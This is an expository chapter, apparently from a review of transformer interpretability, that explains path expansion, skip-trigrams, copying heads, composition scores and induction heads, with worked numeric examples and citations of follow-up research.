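The symbol ⊗ is a tensor product. The matrix on its left mixes information across positions, and the matrix on its right acts on the vector at each position. Id is the identity matrix, which on the left moves no information between positions. Multiplying out a product with one factor per layer gives a sum with one term per path through the model, just as a(1 + b)c becomes ac + abc. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 paths, the direct one and one through each head.

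Elhage and colleagues credit earlier work for the algebra. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had already derived the same decomposition for attention networks of any depth, treating the option of skipping a layer as an extra head. They used it to prove that in a deep network made only of attention, with no residual connections or MLPs, the vectors at all positions rapidly become identical. Because long paths degenerate in this way, they concluded that networks with residual connections rely heavily on short ones.

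That conclusion is encouraging because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. With 12 heads and a residual connection in each layer, two layers have 13² = 169 paths, and twelve layers have 13¹², about 23 trillion. Explaining a deep model term by term is practical only if most of the terms are negligible.

### Freezing the attention patterns

The formula for the logits looks linear in the tokens, but the attention pattern A^h depends on the tokens too, through the softmax:

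A^h = softmax(tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E t).

Replacing one word in a sentence changes what a head can copy from that position. It also changes the head's attention scores, and therefore how much it attends to every other position.

Elhage and colleagues separate the two effects by imagining two runs of the model. The first records every attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns as fixed numbers, whatever the tokens are. The shares A^h_ij are then constants and everything else in the formula is matrix multiplication, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. For example, if a head gives a position a share of 0.5, and its OV circuit would add 4 to a logit for full attention to the word there, that word contributes 2. The contributions of all the words add up to the total.

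Freezing the attention pattern leaves it unexplained. This matters little in a one-layer model, because the QK circuit is another table that one can inspect, but it matters more in later work on circuits between learned features. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that methods for tracing these circuits had taken the observed attention pattern as given.

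### Skip-trigrams

This expansion reduces each head in a one-layer model to two tables over the vocabulary. The QK table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, scores how strongly the current token attends to each possible earlier token. The OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the amount by which attending to that earlier token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. Together, the tables describe three-token patterns such as "keep … in mind". Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams and conclude that a one-layer attention-only model is a bigram model combined with one skip-trigram model per head.

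Large entries in the tables often correspond to recognisable patterns. One entry raises the probability of "nes" after "K" when "Israel" has appeared earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Others handle words that can be tokenized in more than one way. If "Ralph" appeared earlier as a single token and the current token is "R", some heads attend back to "Ralph" and predict "alph". Most heads also raise the probability of the token they attend to, so a word that has been used once becomes more likely to appear again where it would fit. A few heads attend mainly by position, for instance to the previous token, and the tables don't capture these because they describe only which tokens are involved.

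The division into two tables also produces errors that are hard to understand from outside the model. A head can represent a function of three tokens only if it is a product, f₁(earlier, current) × f₂(earlier, next). The current token therefore affects how much the head attends to the earlier token, but not which next tokens the head makes more likely.

For an example with invented numbers, take the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Suppose that a head at "in" gives 0.8 of its attention to "keep", and that the OV table adds 3 to both "mind" and "bay" for full attention to "keep". The head then adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to each. If it attends equally strongly from "at", the result is the same:

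| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| keep … at | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Adding 2.4 to a token's logit multiplies its probability by about 11 relative to any token whose logit the head doesn't change. So the head makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely along with the correct phrases. Other paths can compensate for this error. If the direct path from "in" adds 1 to "mind" and subtracts 1 from "bay", the totals become 3.4 for "mind" and 1.4 for "bay". But this correction applies after every "in", whether or not "keep" came before it.

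Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs, though they think the tradeoff probably helps the model overall. They found the bugs to be very common in the expanded weights, but did not measure how much they hurt performance or test whether they persist in larger models. The examples are still useful evidence for the method, because the researchers derived a specific, odd failure from the weights alone.

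Reading skip-trigrams one at a time misses the effect of other tokens, and the tables do not make this obvious. Attention shares must add up to one, so a token outside a skip-trigram can weaken its effect. If "keep" has a weight of 4 in the softmax and everything else has a combined weight of 1, its share is 4/5 = 0.8. If the context also contains another token with a weight of 4, the share drops to 4/9 ≈ 0.44, and the head adds 1.3 to the logit for "mind" instead of 2.4.

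### Testing heads for copying

Copying seemed to be the most common behaviour, and Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of each head's OV table to detect it without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only scales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. In an OV table, v is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to this combination raises its own logits.

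Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "cat" and "cats", and attending to either one adds 2 to its own logit and 1 to the other's. The table has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 3, for the two tokens together, and 1, for the difference between them. Both are positive, as expected for a copying head. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were significantly copying. The computation takes little compute even though the table is large, because the matrix product AB has the same non-zero eigenvalues as BA, and reordering the product this way gives a 64 by 64 matrix.

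Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that every token promotes itself. A table with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the effects of tokens on themselves, so a positive total shows only that the head copies on average. In this model the diagonal entries were mostly positive too, and reading the weights by hand also suggested copying. Because the three checks agree, the result looks sound for these heads.

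Copying is harder to define in general, because some heads copy information other than individual tokens. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that carry over some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

### Whether a one-layer model is understood

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Twelve heads need 24 tables and the direct path needs one more, for a total of about 62 billion entries. Path expansion makes every number in the description meaningful, but the tables have almost 800 times as many entries as the roughly 79 million weights that generate them.

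Elhage and colleagues compare the result to a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is fully known, and anyone can look up why a particular word became more likely, but nobody can hold all the contents in their head. Single entries can also mislead. A zero may only mean that another head already does the job. Scores in the QK table can't be compared across current tokens, because the softmax depends only on differences within a row, so scores of 5 and 4 produce the same shares of attention as scores of 1 and 0. The tables therefore give a real but weak form of understanding, since they can be used to explain single predictions but don't provide a short account of what the model does.

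A shorter account would have to group tokens together. Friedman and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small, which has MLPs, by writing rules like skip-trigrams over features instead of tokens. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a learned list. For example, one feature in the first layer fires at "then" when "If" has appeared earlier. About 100 such rules described a majority of the features well, though the fit worsened in later layers.

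More than a quarter of the features in the first layer also involved absence rules, in which an earlier token suppresses the output. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", unless the city is Montreal. A few features depended on whether one pattern occurred more often than another. Both kinds of rule would be easy to miss when inspecting the texts that activate a feature most, since a suppressed feature does not fire. However, the evaluation was fairly lenient. It tested whether the rules could distinguish the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 that did not activate it at all, so it provides little evidence about the cases in between.

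### Where the linearity ends

Layer normalization turned out to matter more than its treatment as a superficial detail suggests. It subtracts the average from a stream vector, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and bias to each coordinate. Every step except the division is a fixed linear operation that one can fold into neighbouring weights. Elhage and colleagues treated the division as a variable factor that rescales all the paths passing through it, and noted that this makes it hard to compare paths through different layers.

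But every component affects the divisor. In a simplified version that only divides a vector by its length, a stream of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Suppose one head contributed (3, 0). If the divisor is held at 5, the head appears to contribute (0.6, 0) to the result. Removing the head leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1), so its true effect was (0.6, −0.2), which includes lowering the second coordinate even though the head wrote nothing there.

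Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 small. They compared each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the estimate obtained by fixing the divisor. The two differed on average by 49 per cent of the size of the true effect. The error fell to zero after they replaced the divisor with a constant, one normalization step at a time, while fine-tuning the model.

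Removing layer normalization from GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters raised the loss on a filtered test set by only about 0.03 to 0.1, although the largest model became wildly overconfident on a few unusual sequences outside that set. So Elhage and colleagues were largely right that a transformer can do without layer normalization, but a researcher who ignores it in a model that has it can badly misjudge individual heads.

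MLP layers are a harder obstacle. Since many heads exchange information with them, the share of a transformer's parameters that one can understand without them is smaller than the third that lies outside them. Path expansion can still reach a neuron from either side. In a one-layer model, the inputs to the neurons before the non-linear function are

a = W_I W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E),

where W_I is now the MLP's input matrix. This is the formula for the logits with W_I in place of W_U, and it lists which tokens excite or inhibit each neuron, directly or through each head. On the other side, W_U multiplied by the MLP's output matrix gives each neuron's effect on the logits. But the two halves do not multiply together across the non-linear function, for the same reason that expanded weights failed for the boundary detectors in InceptionV1. A researcher has to interpret the neuron in the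 middle, and this was the step that had proved so difficult.

One way around this is to change the architecture. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies bilinear MLPs, whose weights directly describe interactions between pairs of inputs, so skip-trigrams can be read through the MLP as well as through attention. For predictions of a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one head corresponded to a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" followed by a comma or colon. The approach doesn't help with conventional models, which lack bilinear layers.

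The computer scientist John Hewitt objects more broadly to the language of linearity, including Elhage and colleagues' description of the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure". In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, he argues that the stream is merely additive. Adding a vector at an early layer does not just add a corresponding vector at a later one, because every layer in between responds non-linearly to the change. He concludes that the architecture does not guarantee that the logit lens will work, or that adding a vector will steer a model's behaviour, and that each method has to be justified by its results.

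This is correct for full-size transformers, but the one-layer analysis still holds because that model is linear when attention and normalization are held fixed. In deeper models with MLPs, the sum of paths is still an exact record of what each component wrote on a given input, but it doesn't predict what the later components would have written on a different input.

### Coordinates that matter after all

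Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected if the coordinates are arbitrary, because a large feature should then be spread over many of them.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced this in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced extreme values. They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and rises steeply when a few values are extreme. A hundred numbers split evenly between 1 and −1 have a kurtosis of 1, and changing a single 1 to 20 raises it to about 63. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a stream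 vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then tested possible causes of the extreme values. Layer normalization treats coordinates individually, but the extreme values remained when they used a version without that property. Another possible cause was limited numerical precision, but rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations built into every read and write performed as well as the original. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values appeared in the coordinates where the layers computed, not those of the residual stream. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each weight and so treats the existing axes as special, though they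 did not claim to have proved that Adam was the cause.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, even though that run took about 16 times as many steps. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that a variant of Adam that tracks gradient statistics in rotated coordinates effectively eliminates the extreme values.

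At larger scale, Adam is not the only cause. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, compared versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was about 1,819 with Adam. It was still 361 when they used Muon, an optimiser that does not rescale individual weights, throughout. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with a single shared scale in the normalization layers and an extra matrix next to the embeddings. This is compatible with the earlier finding that normalization was not to blame, because if either cause is enough to produce extreme values, removing only one will not eliminate them.

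This doesn't affect the algebra, because virtual weights are the same in any coordinates. The mistake was to infer what a trained model would look like from its architecture without considering the training algorithm. It is unsettled whether the extreme coordinates represent anything. *From Attention to Activation* suggests that they are a meaningless by-product, because the same ones stand out whatever the input. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features line up with them. If so, looking at single coordinates of the stream would sometimes be informative.

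## How attention heads combine, and how an induction head works

Attention heads in the first layer write their output to the residual stream, where heads in the second layer can read it and build on it. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Without it, a two-layer attention-only model would be equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads, and the extra heads could only add more skip-trigrams.

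### Three kinds of composition

A head reads the stream through three matrices, so an earlier head's output can affect it in three ways:

- Q-composition: W_Q reads the earlier head's output at the current position, which changes the query.
- K-composition: W_K reads it at the positions the later head might attend to, which changes their keys.
- V-composition: W_V reads it at those same positions, which changes what the later head carries across.

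In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied an example each of Q-, K- and V-composition in GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". A duplicate-token head marks the second "John" as a repeat, and an inhibition head reads this signal through its values (V-composition). A mover head, which copies a name to the output, then reads the inhibition head's output into its query (Q-composition) and attends less to "John". Their example of K-composition is the induction head.

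Queries and keys determine attention scores, so Q- and K-composition change where a head attends. In a one-layer model, the score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and, for some heads, on the distance between them. In the second layer, each side of the product also includes the outputs of the first-layer heads:

s_ij = (x⁰_i + Σ_h h(x⁰)_i)ᵀ W_QK (x⁰_j + Σ_h h(x⁰)_j).

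With 12 first-layer heads, each bracket has 13 terms, and multiplying them out gives 169. One term uses only the embeddings, 12 involve Q-composition, 12 involve K-composition, and 144 involve both. Because the first-layer heads have moved information between positions, the score can depend on tokens elsewhere in the text.

V-composition leaves the attention pattern alone and adds a new kind of term to the logits:

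A^h₂ A^h₁ ⊗ W_U W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E.

The V-composition term has the same form as the term for a single head, with A^h₂ A^h₁ as the attention pattern and W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ as the OV matrix, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. For example, a first-layer head might give 0.9 of its attention to the previous token, and a second-layer head 0.8. At position 5, the second head collects information from position 4, where the first head has already written information from position 3. The pair acts as a head that attends two tokens back with an attention weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to a single head like this, because the later head uses the earlier head's output to compute attention scores instead of passing it on.

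A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads but 9,504 possible virtual heads, one for each pair of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues speculated that large models might use virtual heads for jobs too small to need a whole head, such as checking whether a text is in the past tense. They also often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already do that.

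### The composition score

To find out which heads compose, the group compared the matrix through which one head writes with the matrix through which another reads:

score = ‖M W_OV^h₁‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W_OV^h₁‖).

M is the transpose of W_QK^h₂ for Q-composition, W_QK^h₂ itself for K-composition, and W_OV^h₂ for V-composition. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

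Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and W_OV^h₁ has 2 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the first head writes only to the first coordinate. If M has 3 in the same corner and zeros elsewhere, the product has norm 6 and the score is 6/(3 × 2) = 1. If the 3 is in the bottom-right corner instead, the later head reads only the second coordinate, and the score is 0. Two randomly oriented matrices in 768 dimensions score about 1/√768 ≈ 0.04. The group subtracted the average score for random matrices from each pair's score and found that most pairs of heads composed much less than random matrices would.

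The composition score measures the overlap between the directions one head writes to and those another reads from, giving more weight to directions that the matrices amplify. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, consider this weighting a flaw. For two diagonal matrices that both use the whole of a two-dimensional stream, the score is 0.99 if both have diagonal entries 10 and 1, but 0.14 if one has them in the opposite order, although the two heads still share the same space. Their alternative, the projection kernel, measures only the overlap between the two spaces, so it gives the same result in both cases. In a two-layer attention-only model, it clearly linked two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score identified only one of these links and was relatively high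 for many unrelated pairs.

The score works even less well in larger models. Merullo and colleagues found that heads known to interact in GPT-2 small did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The results became much clearer when they split each head's matrix into 64 simpler pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. One piece of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. This method worked for their examples of Q- and V-composition, but no piece stood out for the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head.

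A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the connection on any given text. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used the norms of the same matrix products to map connections between heads, and they describe these norms as measuring potential rather than actual communication. Across GPT-2 small, the correlation between these norms and how closely the heads' activity rose and fell together was −0.03, though it reached 0.20 within the middle and late layers. The score is therefore most useful for choosing which pairs of heads to examine.

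### An induction head at work

Elhage and colleagues used the score to identify, in a two-layer model, a first-layer head that mainly attends to the previous token and several second-layer heads that read its output into their keys. They named the second-layer heads induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

Take the sequence A B C A, with a special start token in front, as in their models. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. At B, for example, it writes something equivalent to "preceded by A". The induction head then forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, and its queries and values from the tokens themselves:

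| Position | Token | Key | Query matches the key | Match available | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | none | none | close to zero |
| 1 | A | "preceded by start" | "preceded by A" | none | A |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | "preceded by B" | none | B |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | "preceded by C" | none | C |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | "preceded by A" | position 2 | A |

The queries at positions 1, 2 and 3 each match the key at the next position, but a head can't attend to later tokens. With no match available, the head attends mostly to the start token, which has almost no effect. At position 4, the query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends to B. Its OV circuit then reads the value there and raises the logit for B as the next token.

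In an example with invented numbers, a match scores 8, the start token scores 3 and every other position scores 0. At C there is no match, so the start token gets e³/(e³ + 3) = 0.87 of the attention. At the second A, the match at position 2 gets e⁸/(e⁸ + e³ + 3) = 0.992. If full attention to B would make the OV circuit add 5 to B's logit, the head adds about 4.96, which makes B about 140 times more likely relative to tokens whose logits the head doesn't change.

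The shift in the keys is what makes this work. In the expansion of the attention scores, the relevant term is

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E) t_(j−1),

assuming that the previous-token head attends only to the previous token. The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before position j. If it gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to whatever came after the earlier copy.

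In a sequence A B … A, a one-layer model can't in general predict B after the second A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information at first, so an earlier layer has to copy information about the first A to B's position. A copying head in a one-layer model can attend to B from the second A only if its tables already list B as a plausible token after A. An induction head doesn't need such an entry because it uses what followed A earlier in the text.

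Induction heads also need Q-composition when the current token is masked. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) studied small diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Every masked position has the same embedding, so the embedding can't provide a useful query. Instead, first-layer heads write information about the neighbouring tokens at both the mask and the position that holds the answer, and a second-layer head matches the two. In each induction head, the term that used the same kind of neighbour information for both the query and the key added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, while every other term added less than 2.4.

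### Testing the account

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the behaviour on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, where the heads helped to complete repeated names such as "Dursley". Because one well-known paragraph is weak evidence, they also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow each other don't help on such text, yet the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. This is strong evidence of the heads' behaviour, but it doesn't establish the mechanism behind it.

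The account requires an induction head's OV circuit to copy the token it attends to, and its QK circuit to match identical tokens through the previous-token head. The group checked the weights for both properties, using the eigenvalue measure it had used to detect copying in one-layer models. On a plot of the two measures, all the induction heads fell in the corner where the eigenvalues of both matrices are overwhelmingly positive.

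The group had picked these heads for their large K-composition and then examined the K-composition term as evidence, which could seem circular. They replied that a large term need not be positive. Reversing the sign of every entry in a matrix leaves its norm unchanged but turns every positive eigenvalue negative, so the selection could not have guaranteed positive eigenvalues. It also gave no reason to expect them in the OV circuits. The reply seems right, although, as in the one-layer analysis, the eigenvalues show matching only on average.

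The group also needed to check whether it could ignore virtual heads. The composition scores suggested that each one was unimportant, but many small contributions could still add up. Virtual heads exist only as terms in an expanded equation, so there is no single activation to remove. Instead, the group ran the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. The loss now reflects the direct path alone.
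3. Run it with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2. Save the new outputs that the heads compute. The loss now includes each head acting alone on the embeddings.
4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. This brings in pairs of heads.

The difference in loss between one step and the next is the marginal contribution of each order of terms. A one-number model shows why this works. Suppose the embedding is 1 and each layer has one head that multiplies its input by a fixed number, 0.5 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. Step 2 gives 1, and the saved outputs are 0.5 and 0.2. Step 3 gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. During step 3, the second head receives 1.5 and computes 0.3. Step 4 uses that 0.3 and gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. The extra 0.1 is 0.2 × 0.5, the contribution of the virtual head.

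In the two-layer model, virtual heads had only a small marginal effect on the loss. The group concluded that the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer, mattered more. The method used to measure this effect fixes the attention patterns, so it tests only V-composition and leaves intact the K-composition that makes induction possible.

### A bug, and more than one source of information

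The original diagram of composition scores was wrong because the group's software library reordered matrix products to save time on large matrices. Reordering is safe for eigenvalues, which the copying test uses, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB has norm 0 and BA has norm 1.

The library had accidentally measured how much a second-layer head built its query from the subspace into which the first-layer head had moved information. An induction head should do this, so the mistaken score highlighted induction and filtered out other kinds of composition. The heads had therefore passed a more specific test than the group realised. But the mistaken score was also a norm, which ignores sign, so the reply to the objection that the argument is circular still holds.

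The corrected figure still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the original description of the model as having significant composition with only one first-layer head was wrong. The error affected only that diagram, so the random-token test, the eigenvalues and the step-by-step ablation are still valid.

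Other work confirms that real induction heads use more information than the minimal mechanism needs. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested the simple account in a different two-layer model with eight heads per layer. It replaced the inputs that the account treats as irrelevant with inputs from another text. Replacing the induction heads' outputs entirely had raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction is often useful. The post then measured how much of this difference each claim recovered:

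| Claim | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Values come only from the token embeddings | 90% |
| Keys come only from the previous token, through the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries come only from the token embeddings | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The combined figure rose to 76 per cent when the post allowed for the average attention of all the first-layer heads and let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens. One reason may be that a longer match is better evidence of repetition. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so at the second "urs" the preceding "D" also matches. The figure reached 91 per cent when the post left untouched the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads, which mostly attend to copies of the current token. That version of the hypothesis is easier to satisfy because it specifies less about the mechanism.

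A trained model can also contain several copies of the circuit. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model to label images from examples. Three previous-token heads fed several induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing between them. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy from 99.99 per cent by only about one percentage point, yet that head could reach 98 per cent on its own. Removing any other single head had almost no effect, so a researcher could easily conclude that those heads do nothing.

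Removing a whole group avoids this problem. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from the language model Pythia 1B cut its accuracy on artificial induction tasks from 4.05 per cent to zero, while removing random heads did not lower it. This result fits the claim that induction depends on the earlier heads, but the low starting accuracy makes it modest evidence.

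These results support the minimal mechanism as the core of what induction heads do, but not as a full description of a trained head, which may match several tokens at once and draw on several earlier heads.

### The same mechanism in terms of features

The 2021 analysis described heads through eigenvalues because the group had no way to extract features from the residual stream. In July 2025, Olah restated it in terms of features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes. For any feature X, he defined two related features. Prev(X) means that X was present at the previous token, and say(X) makes the model produce an output that would trigger X. The heads then have short descriptions:

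- A copying head's OV circuit turns X into say(X).
- A previous-token head's OV circuit turns X into prev(X).
- An induction head's QK circuit matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key, and its OV circuit turns the feature it finds there into say(X).

In the sequence A B C A, a previous-token head in an earlier layer records at B's position that the preceding token was A. The induction head's query at the final A matches that record, so the head attends to B. Its OV circuit then raises the logit for B as the next token.

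Olah suggests, citing *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), that the direction for prev(X) is often the direction for X multiplied by a matrix. This lets the model tell "B preceded by A" from "A preceded by B", which it couldn't do by adding the features alone, since A + B equals B + A. For example, suppose A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the matrix moves the first two coordinates to the last two. Then prev(A) is (0, 0, 1, 0) and prev(B) is (0, 0, 0, 1), so "B preceded by A" is B + prev(A), or (0, 1, 1, 0), and "A preceded by B" is A + prev(B), or (1, 0, 0, 1).

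This is why it made sense to look for positive eigenvalues. In a small model, token embeddings roughly represent the simplest features X, and unembedding directions roughly represent the matching features say(X). A table of how strongly a copying head turns each X into each say(Y) should therefore have large positive entries on its diagonal, where X and Y are the same, and small entries elsewhere. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, so they are positive. The same argument applies to the QK circuit, where the previous-token head turns X into prev(X) and the induction head matches prev(X) with X, so the combined table is again roughly diagonal.

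Suppose instead that attending to A raised the logit of B by 1, attending to B raised that of C by 1, and attending to C raised that of A by 1. The table of these effects has the same norm as the table for a copying head, in which each token raises its own logit by 1. But its eigenvalues are 1 and the complex pair −0.5 ± 0.87i, while the copying table's are all 1. The eigenvalues therefore help to show whether a head links each token to itself, which the norm can't do because it measures only the strength of the connection.

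The restatement also allows for longer matches. Olah describes induction heads as matching a query token preceded by Y with a key token that has Y two positions before it (in his notation, prev(Y) in the query matches prev(prev(Y)) in the key). This is consistent with the corrected diagram, in which some induction heads use information from several earlier tokens.

The note interprets the 2021 results more clearly but doesn't test them again. However, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports features of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Mary" features in the query that interact with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key.

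### What an attention pattern leaves out

An induction head's attention pattern partly shows which words mattered to a prediction. At the second A in A B C A, the head attends strongly to B and copies it, so the model predicts B.

But the first A hardly appears in the induction head's attention pattern, even though it determines where the head attends. Replacing it with D would change the key at B to "preceded by D", and the match would disappear. The previous-token head's pattern shows only that each position attends to the one before it, not that a later head uses this information to find repeated text. To discover that, a researcher has to trace the K-composition between the two heads.

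A head can also attend strongly to a position while moving little information from it. When an induction head finds no match, it attends to the start token, where the value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore often multiplied each attention share by the length of the value vector at that position. With a share of 0.87 and a value vector of length 0.05, the start token gets a weight of only 0.04. This correction shows how much information the head moves from each position, but it doesn't explain why the head attended there.

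Gradient-based methods, which measure how much a tiny change in an input would change the output, can also miss the first A. If a position's attention share is p, that share changes with the position's score at a rate of p(1 − p). The rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but only about 0.008 at the 0.992 in the example above. As the share on B approaches 1, the gradient passed back through its score to the first A therefore shrinks toward zero, even though that token caused the head to attend to B.

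## Whether the same circuits appear in larger and different models

Olah and colleagues based the universality claim in *Zoom In* on a comparison of vision models. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19, InceptionV1 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different architectures. A couple of low-level features also formed repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch, and in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. The group called this evidence anecdotal. They had not compared the features systematically and did not know whether low-level vision was typical or an exception.

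Other researchers had already found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but two neurons can correlate without detecting the same thing. Suppose that 100 photographs include 20 dogs, 2 cats and nothing else with fur. If a dog detector outputs 1 for the dogs, a fur detector outputs 1 for the dogs and cats, and both output 0 otherwise, their correlation is 0.94. Olah and colleagues therefore wanted proof in two stages. Researchers would first characterise several features well enough to show that those features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. They would then find matching features across several layers of each model and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. For example, they could show that the same curve-shaped grids of positive weights connect early and late curve detectors in VGG19 as in InceptionV1.

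### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the universality claim into two versions. Strong universality means the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

They tested both versions on small networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group. The simplest example is addition on a clock face. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, 3 + 4 = 2. The network represents each number as a rotation, combines the two rotations, and compares the result with the rotation for each possible answer c. On a clock with n hours, the score for c is

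score(c) = 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

where k is the number of full turns that the rotation makes in one trip around the clock. The network can use different values of k. For 3 + 4 on the five-hour clock, two of them give these scores:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| k = 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |

Both give the highest score to the correct answer. A network can also add them, which gives 4 for the correct answer and −1 for every other answer. So two networks can run the same algorithm with different features.

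Chughtai and colleagues examined in detail one network that had learned to combine permutations of five objects, which form a group with 120 elements. The network relied on two representations, the counterparts of k here, which accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in its logits. Keeping only that part of the logits cut the test loss by 70 per cent. Networks with other architectures, groups and random seeds (the random numbers that set a network's starting weights) learned the same algorithm, but they varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. This is good evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, though only on a task with several exact solutions, and a network learning to detect curves may have fewer options.

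### Induction heads during training

The main test case in language models has been the induction head. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They could not read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualified if it attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token and raised the logit of the token it attended to.

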